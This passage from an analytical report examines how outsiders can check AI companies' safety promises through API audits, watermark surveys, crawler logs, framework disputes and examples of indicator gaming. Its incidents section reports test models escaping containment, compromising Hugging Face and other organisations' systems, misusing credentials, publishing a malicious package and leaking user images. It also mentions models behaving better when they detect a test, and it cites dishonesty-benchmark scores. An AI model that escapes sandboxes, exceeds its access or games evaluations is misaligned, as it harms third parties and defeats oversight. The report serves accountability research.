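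Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine providers, that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from the models Meta had published. Some services were further from Meta's version than a completely different model would be. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, had co-founded one of the nine providers, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Its code is public, so others can repeat the test.

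With 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 15 as evidence that the output differs. But a provider can cause a difference without serving the wrong model, for instance by adding its own standing instructions or changing the setting that controls how varied the answers are.

A provider that wants to cheat can also make itself much harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several tests against such evasion:

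- Programs trained to recognise a model's style were right only about half the time when they had to tell an original from its quantized copy, which is no better than guessing. In earlier research, similar programs had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy.
- Asking the model what it was revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make it name another company.
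- When a provider sent only 20% of requests to the quantized copy, the equality test flagged it no more often than it would flag an honest one.
- Scores on standard exams barely moved. One Llama model scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its quantized copy 77.8%.

Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. But providers can withhold these figures, and in March 2025 Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service supplied none. The paper concludes that no software method can reliably catch a provider determined to cheat. Special hardware could certify which model is running, but the provider would have to install it.

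A newer method is better at detecting partial substitution. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) is based on the observation that an honest provider's settings shift all of its answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the real one would be unlikely to give. The test adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers that still look unlikely. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 7% for each of the 26 services tested that appeared honest. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, never caught it in the set-ups where the company tried them.

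But the method did badly in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform with ordinary user settings. It caught none of the cases with 10% substitution and only 7% of those with 25%. This set-up is close to the case that would matter most for a safety promise, in which a developer quietly serves an older version of its own model.

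All the strongest tests also need a trusted copy of the advertised model, which outsiders have only if the company lets people download it. Nobody outside the companies can run a reference copy of GPT or Claude. Gao and colleagues point out that a tester can instead compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the model ever matched its system card.

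### Looking for marks on generated images

Outsiders can check a newly generated image for marks that identify it as AI-generated without a trusted copy of the model. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, including one of a PhD student and one clear deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for information about their origin, ran the available watermark detectors, and read each product's documentation and any public code.

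Machine-readable marks were found in images from 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though for five of those systems only some of the images had them. Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) always put one on the image, and another five let users remove it, sometimes for a fee.

The big developers did much better than average. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own products used machine-readable marks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Adobe's Firefly all had them, and all four owners had signed the White House commitments. Only two of the ten systems hosted on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, used such marks, although the developers of the underlying models often marked images in their own products. A company can therefore keep its promise in its own products while other people use its model to produce unmarked images.

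Two images per system is a very small sample. By the arithmetic above, two marked images rule out only a rate of unmarked images higher than about 78%. The small sample matters less if a system marks either every image or none, as software often does, but the five inconsistent systems show that not all do. Rijsbosch and colleagues also accepted a company's documentation as sufficient evidence of a mark, so some of the 38% could rest on self-reports. They may also have missed marks that companies used without disclosing them, because each kind of invisible watermark needs a matching detector and they could test for only two kinds.

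Twelve systems put the information in the file's metadata, the descriptive text stored alongside the picture, and six of them used only metadata. Social media sites often strip out metadata, so an audit of pictures found there would measure what both the sites and the generators do.

The results also cover only early 2025. The European Union's AI Act was due to make marking compulsory from August 2026, and marks added after that date may show only that a company is obeying the law, as may the labels on Chinese products.

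### Checking crawlers in server logs

AI companies collect training data and current information with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to slow down or keep out. *terms.txt* (2026) explains that the file expresses a preference and does not block access. Several AI companies have publicly promised to respect it. This promise is not one of the safety commitments described earlier, but it is unusually easy to check because every visit leaves a record on a computer that the AI company doesn't control.

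Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested four versions of the robots.txt file on a busy site at their university, each for two weeks. The first version was permissive. In the second they asked most crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, in the third to visit only one section of the site, and in the fourth to stay out. The table shows the share of each crawler's behaviour that complied.

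| Crawler | Promised to respect the file? | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
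| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

This design solves a problem that made tax cuts hard to judge. The researchers chose the date of each change themselves and used the permissive file to measure how each crawler behaved without a restriction. That baseline matters because many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between pages, so Amazonbot's 97% is poor evidence that it was obeying the request to wait. Its 100% in the final test is much better evidence, because its behaviour changed sharply when the ban appeared.

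Low scores also need careful interpretation. The 30-second wait is not part of the official robots.txt standard, so ClaudeBot's 48% score doesn't clearly break a promise to follow the standard. A crawler may also use an old copy of the file. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. Infrequent checks could explain some visits after a rule changed, though a company that promises to respect the file should arguably read it more often.

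Applebot's 4% may not be a breach. Apple says in its published guidance that Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler when a file names Google's crawler but not Applebot. The file in the experiment let Google's crawler in and did not mention Applebot. An earlier six-month study, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), found that Applebot respected the file, as did six of the other eight AI crawlers that visited uninvited. Both studies found that Bytespider ignored the file, but ByteDance had not promised to respect it.

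Crawlers identify themselves, so anyone can pretend to be GPTBot. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which network each visit came from. Almost all of GPTBot's visits (99.76%) came from Microsoft's network, and most of the crawlers with suspicious visits had fewer than five on average. Impostors therefore probably explain little of the misconduct in this experiment, although the university's filters may have blocked some before their visits were logged.

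A company that sends out a crawler without a recognisable name is harder to detect, because the visit appears in the site's log but the owner may be unable to tell whose it was. A company can also obtain pages from a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl without visiting the site. The logs can therefore show that a named crawler broke the rules, but they can't rule out that a company obtained the site's content in another way.

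### The objection to black-box tests

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why tests of this kind may be too weak to support a serious audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the result. Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

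An auditor can run more kinds of tests with what Casper and colleagues call white-box access, meaning access to a model's inner workings. The auditor can use the model's calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is often far more efficient than trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to check whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide.

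The paper illustrates the difference with a model that flatters its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for signs of this, but white-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal state contains any trace of the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to base the flattery on, which is stronger evidence that it isn't flattering the user than any number of conversations without signs of flattery. Methods for reading internal states are still imperfect, as the paper acknowledges.

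*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a black-box test can show that a safeguard fails but not why. That is a serious limitation for someone trying to repair the model. It matters less to someone checking a promise, because if the safeguard fails, the company has not blocked the requests it promised to block, whatever the cause.

The main reply to the objection is that refuting a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. If a company says its model never gives a certain kind of help, one verified example proves the claim wrong, regardless of how the model works internally. Casper and colleagues accept this point, writing that black-box methods can show that failures exist but can't rule them out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) goes further and argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields evidence about how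 the system behaves. An auditor who read all of a company's documents but never used its product could miss a safeguard that didn't work.

Few companies promise that a model will never fail, so a single failure seldom shows that a company broke its commitment. Outsiders can still refute a claimed failure rate. Suppose a company says that its model fails on fewer than 1% of requests of a certain kind, and a tester finds 12 failures in 300 independent requests of that kind. If the true rate were 1%, the tester would expect three failures, and the chance of 12 or more would be below one in 10,000. The company could reply that the tester's requests were harder than the ones it had in mind. Outsiders could easily check that reply if the company had published its test questions or a precise description of them.

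A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than the statistics imply if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

### What a model's answers cannot show

Some promises concern events that can't be detected from a model's answers. If a company promises to test a model before releasing it, the released model will give the same answers whether the tests took place a month before release, a week after or never. The company may have fixed a well-behaved model's faults only after customers found them, or it may have found a badly behaved model's faults in time and released it anyway.

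An outsider also can't conclude from a refusal that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model may refuse a question about weapons that it could answer. Companies can measure such abilities more directly, on versions that ordinary customers can't use. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of system cards, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills partly on a version that refused less often, and Anthropic used versions trained only to be helpful when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could run political influence campaigns.

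Outsiders also cannot query a model that the company keeps to itself. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 described it as less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, which the general public could not use. Even extensive testing of Opus 4.7 would not have shown what Mythos would do or what Anthropic's staff were using it for.

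## What can documents, dates and incidents show?

A released model's answers can't show which rule its developer applied before the release, but the developer's documents sometimes can. To check a promise this way, an outsider sets its exact wording beside a dated event and asks whether both can stand:

1. Find the version of the promise in force on the day, since companies revise their safety frameworks.
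2. Establish what happened and when, preferably from something the company published for another purpose, such as a product announcement.
3. List the readings of the promise under which the event is not a breach.
4. Look for evidence that separates those readings, and give more weight to anything people wrote before the dispute began.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, does this systematically. Its public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of several cases, including xAI's release of a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying. The group wants stricter rules, so its interpretations need checking against the companies' documents. In three disputes from 2026, those documents support most of its factual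 claims but don't settle some of its conclusions.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The model was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its safety framework calls for extra safeguards.

The promise is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the risks and required safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity. One risk is that such a model might get round OpenAI's own controls if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", but does not mention autonomy.

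OpenAI almost certainly lacked the full safeguards. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document its framework uses to show that protections are sufficient.

OpenAI argued that the framework didn't require those safeguards for this model. In a note in the card, it calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant the requirement to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

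OpenAI's reading is possible, because a safeguard presumably addresses the risk listed beside it. But a second table in the framework already calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area, so the cybersecurity requirement would add very little if it also applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI could reply that the second table lists only "potential" responses. However, the framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with misalignment. That suggests OpenAI should have argued the point in a safeguards report, with evidence, instead of using it as a reason not to write one.

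Evidence from before the dispute also favours the Midas Project, though not decisively. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, had interpreted the rule much as the Midas Project later did, but with the qualifier "probably". In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, that it expected its models to reach the High threshold "in the near future". It therefore had almost three months to correct the wording, but it published its clarification in the system card for the first model to which the rule applied.

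Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders can't tell whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for this, and its card contains mixed evidence. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage cyber operations. The documents make it likely that OpenAI departed from the natural reading of its rule, but they do not prove what the company originally meant or that the missing safeguards made the model dangerous.

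### Google's Deep Think update

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page gives the date of each version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, so anyone can confirm that version 3.0 applied in February 2026. In that version, the company committed to assess the risks of each new frontier model, and to do so again for later versions of a model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

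On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model uses more computing power on a problem before it answers. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google DeepMind's accompanying *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explained how the company ran its benchmarks but gave no safety results. The previous generation did have its own system card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

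According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked about safety evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* calls the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. On release day, the software developer Simon Willison inferred that Deep Think had been the public's first exposure to the 3.1 family. Google's later statements support his inference. *Gemini Drop February 2026* (2026) lists Deep Think as part of the 3.1 release, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* describes the mode as built on 3.1 Pro and gives the same score of 84.6%.

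The scores point the same way, but the comparison of 84.6% with 31.1% mixes two changes, a newer model and more computing power. An earlier preview of Deep Think had already reached 45.1%, at about 100 times the cost of Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. All four scores are needed to separate the changes:

| ARC-AGI-2 score | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think |
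|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Most of the total gain of 53.5 percentage points seems to have come from the newer model. Changing the model accounts for 46.0 points without Deep Think and 39.5 with it, or 86% and 74% of the total. The lower figure may include improvements to Deep Think itself.

The spokesperson's first answer was therefore wrong, or at best misleading. But Gallagher exaggerates in suggesting that Deep Think ran on "an entirely new model", since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro.

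*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports Google's revised position that the framework did not require new tests, but that the company had run some and would share them. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made the best argument for this position. He pointed out that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power people use on each question, so a determined user could already get similar results from an existing model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had also described Deep Think as "an optional setting".

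Brown's argument became much weaker once it emerged that the model had changed too. Google advertised 3.1 Pro as having more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there was no material increase. Google had also treated Deep Think as needing separate tests before, since it held the mode back for further safety testing when it launched Gemini 3, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

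None of this proves that Google skipped an assessment, because Google promised to assess the model but not to publish the results by release day. The card for 3.1 Pro reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", in which the model reached none of the critical thresholds. It does not indicate whether Google ran the tests before or after 12 February. Outsiders can show that people used the updated model for a week before any safety results were public, but they have to rely on Google for the date of the tests.

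A similar case would now be harder to establish because version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a second condition. A later version of a model needs a full assessment only if Google also believes that the increase in ability could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Outsiders can't observe that belief the way they can a benchmark score. The timing doesn't prove that the dispute prompted the change, and the same revision tightened other rules by adding lower warning levels for some risks.

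### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing ability for every category except manipulation.

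In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI did not publish tiers for its next three releases (a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September). None of their system cards mentions the tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted specific regulations.

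In the policy, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". This wording is weaker than the commitment Forlini describes, which is to give every model a tier in every category. A system card without tiers is therefore compatible with the policy if OpenAI published the details elsewhere or had a good reason not to use tiers.

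For some categories, the missing label may also matter little because a reader can work it out. The description of Tier 3 for cyber offence is almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so a reader can conclude that Astra belongs in Tier 3. The same method works for biological and chemical weapons, where Tier 2 matches High.

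It doesn't work for loss of control, because the tiers for that risk depend on, among other things, whether a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, and the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. This is the strongest part of the complaint. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment, so it would have difficulty arguing that an estimate of this risk was inappropriate. It could still argue that an estimate was impracticable, since its framework also describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

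OpenAI's reply is some evidence that it did not publish the tiers in another document. Naming such a document would have been the easiest way to end the dispute, but the statements Forlini quotes do not name one. OpenAI probably did not publish tiers for these models. Whether it assigned them internally is unknown, and whether it had to publish them depends on how "practicable" is interpreted.

Astra received a Critical rating. OpenAI's older framework, from 2025, called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Holding OpenAI to that rule requires first establishing which version of the framework applied in September 2026 and what safeguards the company had specified by then.

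### Promises of money, staff and computing power

A promise to devote resources to safety is harder to check than a promise about a release, because resource use has no launch date and leaves few public records. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

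That wording allows very different amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and that it went on to use 50 units in the first year and twice as much in each year after that. Its total over four years would be

50 + 100 + 200 + 400 = 750 units

Read literally, the pledge is for 20 units, or 2.7% of that total. A reader who took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI used would expect 150 units. The pledge also had no annual schedule, so the company could use almost none of the pledged amount for three years and still intend to keep its commitment.

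The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had not delivered the 20%. These accounts are good evidence that the team was short of computing power. They don't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because less than a quarter of the four years had passed and OpenAI could have given the rest to other researchers working on the same problem. But OpenAI published no figures showing that it had.

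Without those accounts, outsiders would have had only indirect signs. Job advertisements and staff lists show whether a company is building a team, but not whether the team has enough chips. Publications are somewhat more informative. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one from the GPT-4 family, so the team clearly had access to powerful models. An outsider could estimate the computing power used in such experiments from the size of the models and the amount of training. This would be a lower bound on the team's total, because it leaves out failed and unpublished work.

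Departures are easy to notice and to overinterpret. In a team of 25 where each person has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, three or four departures a year are normal. If people decide independently, eight or more would leave in only about 2.5% of years. But colleagues often leave together for a new company or a better offer, so even eight departures are weak evidence of any particular motive. A specific reason given by someone who left, such as refused requests for computing power, is much better evidence than the number of departures.

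Silence from former staff is limited evidence that a company kept its commitments, because they may have strong financial reasons not to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing vested shares if they criticised the company.

### Incidents in outside systems

An incident can expose a failure that no document mentions. In 2026, AI models reached real organisations' systems during tests that their developers believed were contained. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out who discovered what, and when.

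On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI first treated this mainly as a security breach. It concluded only later that the breach was part of a broader pattern, in which models completed difficult tasks using methods their developers had not intended.

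The disclosure led Anthropic to search its test transcripts. It found that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Claude's test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in tests run with an outside partner had left the machines online. The earliest incident was in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before anyone recognised it.

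Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. One likely reason is that some intrusions look like ordinary use. At one organisation, Claude obtained an application's credentials and used them to enter a database with several hundred rows of real data. A login with valid credentials may not trigger an alarm, and an organisation that doesn't know an AI company is running tests has no reason to check its logs for signs of them.

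Some traces were public, but hard to find or short-lived. Another Claude model published a malicious package in Python's public package registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A researcher who checked the registry's current packages once a day, at a random time, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing it.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent internal data, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, to outside websites. The images were on image-hosting sites behind unlisted links, which anyone with the address could open but almost nobody would find by chance. Some were still accessible when Axios reported the story.

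These incidents support only limited conclusions about safety promises. They are strong evidence that the containment of the tests failed, but weak evidence about the products customers use, because both companies had reduced or removed their usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what happened.

They also revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards should help prevent harms like the breach at Hugging Face. But the rule covers large-scale internal deployment, and a test with deliberately reduced safeguards may not qualify.

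The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed restrictions or tried to. As Brinsa notes, many were failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI says that when it replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, a new monitoring system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. A company may therefore report more incidents because it installed a better monitor, even if its models behave no worse, or report none because its monitor is poor.

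For an incident to become public evidence, someone has to look at the trace, recognise it and report it:

chance of a public report = chance someone looks × chance they recognise it × chance they report it

With invented values of 30%, 50% and 60%, the public would hear about only 9% of such incidents. If there were no false reports, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.91, so it would lower a 20% estimated probability of an incident to only about 18.5%. Silence after a search that would find and report 90% of incidents would lower it to about 2.4%. A company that announces it has found no further incidents should therefore disclose how many transcripts it searched, how it searched them, and how many known incidents the same search would have caught.

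## How can a company satisfy the indicator and not the promise?

A company games an indicator when it improves the indicator without improving the conduct it is meant to show. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. Companies have no reason to alter an indicator until something depends on it, such as a product launch, a fine or a ranking. They may then find it easier to alter the indicator than their conduct.

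The likelihood ratio measures how much this weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, a sign appeared in 60% of breaches and 10% of kept promises, so seeing it raised the chance of a breach from 20% to 60%, and not seeing it lowered the chance to 10%. Suppose companies learn to hide the sign in two thirds of the breaches where it used to appear, so that it appears in only 20% of breaches. Seeing it then raises the chance of a breach from 20% to only 33%, and not seeing it lowers the chance from 20% to only 18%.

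### Behaving well only during the test

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of the exhaust from three diesel cars, taken with portable equipment on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road too, so the difference between road and laboratory driving could not explain Volkswagen's results.

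In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests. In these tests, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, and the driver hardly turns the steering wheel. The software identified a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

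The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the deception only after California's regulator found that the repaired cars still polluted too much and officials threatened not to approve the next year's models. Someone who finds a similar gap in an AI model's behaviour usually can't threaten to withhold approval.

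Polluters can also cut emissions only on the days they are monitored, without using software. Under the Clean Air Act, many American air monitors take a reading only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite measurements of particles in the air to compare those days with the other five. Pollution was about 1.6% higher on the unmonitored days. Weekly habits such as commuting can't explain this, because the monitored days fall on each day of the week in turn.

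Zou found that the effect came mainly from periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. A warning that persuades people to drive less is legal and cleans the air that day. But residents also breathe the air on the other five days, which the official record leaves out.

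A difference of 1.6% is far smaller than Volkswagen's factor of 35, and nobody could have detected it from one month of data in one city. In both cases, a second measurement that the polluters had not prepared for exposed the gaming. An AI company could copy Volkswagen's method by recognising the questions in a well-known benchmark and sending them to a more cautious model. Outsiders would then need to test it with questions the company had not seen.

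### Choosing which version the testers see

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could enter several private versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The ranking's operators replied that any developer could test models before release, and that this helped developers find the version people liked best.

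Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of σ. The expected value of the highest of k scores then exceeds the true value by about

- 1.5σ when k is 10
- 2.0σ when k is 27

If the error is typically 10 points, a company that tests 27 identical versions and publishes the best score could expect that score to be about 20 points too high. The ranking's operators can remove this advantage by scoring the winner again on fresh votes. If the versions really differ, the operators can reasonably argue that choosing the best one is ordinary product development, provided the company then releases it.

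In April 2025, Meta advertised second place in the ranking for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. Meta had labelled this version as experimental, but it released a different one to the public, which later ranked about 32nd.

Safety tests can go wrong in the same way without any attempt to mislead. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators were given an early version of the model, while most of the results in the card come from the final one. Companies share early versions because evaluators need time to test before a release, which is a good reason. But the evaluators' findings then apply to a model that customers never used, unless someone repeats at least some of the tests on the final version.

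### Cleaning the place where inspectors look

Meta publishes a searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms. In Japan, regulators were pressing the company over fraud. Reuters reported at the end of 2025, from internal documents, that Meta's staff had worked out which search terms people there used to find scam advertisements in the library, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent. One document shows that they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. According to Reuters, the documents described the aim as making such advertisements harder for regulators, investigators and journalists to find, and Meta later added the method to a playbook for other countries.

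Meta replied that an advertisement it deletes from the library also disappears from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams for users. Each deletion does remove a scam, but the total may have fallen by much less than the search results did. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual searches find 100 of them. Deleting those 100 would clear the search results but remove only 10% of the scams.

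Searching with new terms would show whether Meta had reduced scams in general. If it had, those searches would also find fewer scams. Similarly, if an AI company has blocked every published jailbreak, a tester can rewrite the prompts to find out whether the company fixed the weakness or only blocked those examples.

### Landing just inside a threshold

In August 2025, xAI (2025) adopted an unusually clear rule in its *Risk Management Framework*, its safety framework at the time. A model was acceptable for deployment only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. In MASK, a model answers in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and is separately asked what it believes. The first answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mocked the 50% limit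 as far too lenient.

xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) six days after the date on the framework. The card reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% but doesn't mention the limit. xAI argues in the card that the score raises no serious concerns because the model is for writing software and the company didn't expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. The company also suggests that the high score may come partly from safety training that taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests.

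The rule made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use this one for general chat. Gallagher adds that loss of control, the risk the limit was meant to address, is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own than for one that only talks. xAI had a possible defence in the last section of its framework, which allows that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. But the framework's example is a release to trusted parties, and xAI did not use this argument in the card. xAI probably departed from its own rule, though it published the number that lets outsiders check.

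The excuse about coding doesn't apply to xAI's next release, which was a general-purpose model. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. This card doesn't mention the limit either. It also contradicts another part of the framework, where xAI wrote that it used the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, to tell its models not to deceive users. According to the card, Grok 4 Fast's system prompt contained no explicit instruction of this kind. Adding one lowered the rates to 21% and 54%, so the model would still have been over the limit when answering without reasoning.

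The table also includes scores from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and two later cards.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, not reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
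| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | Regraded MASK |

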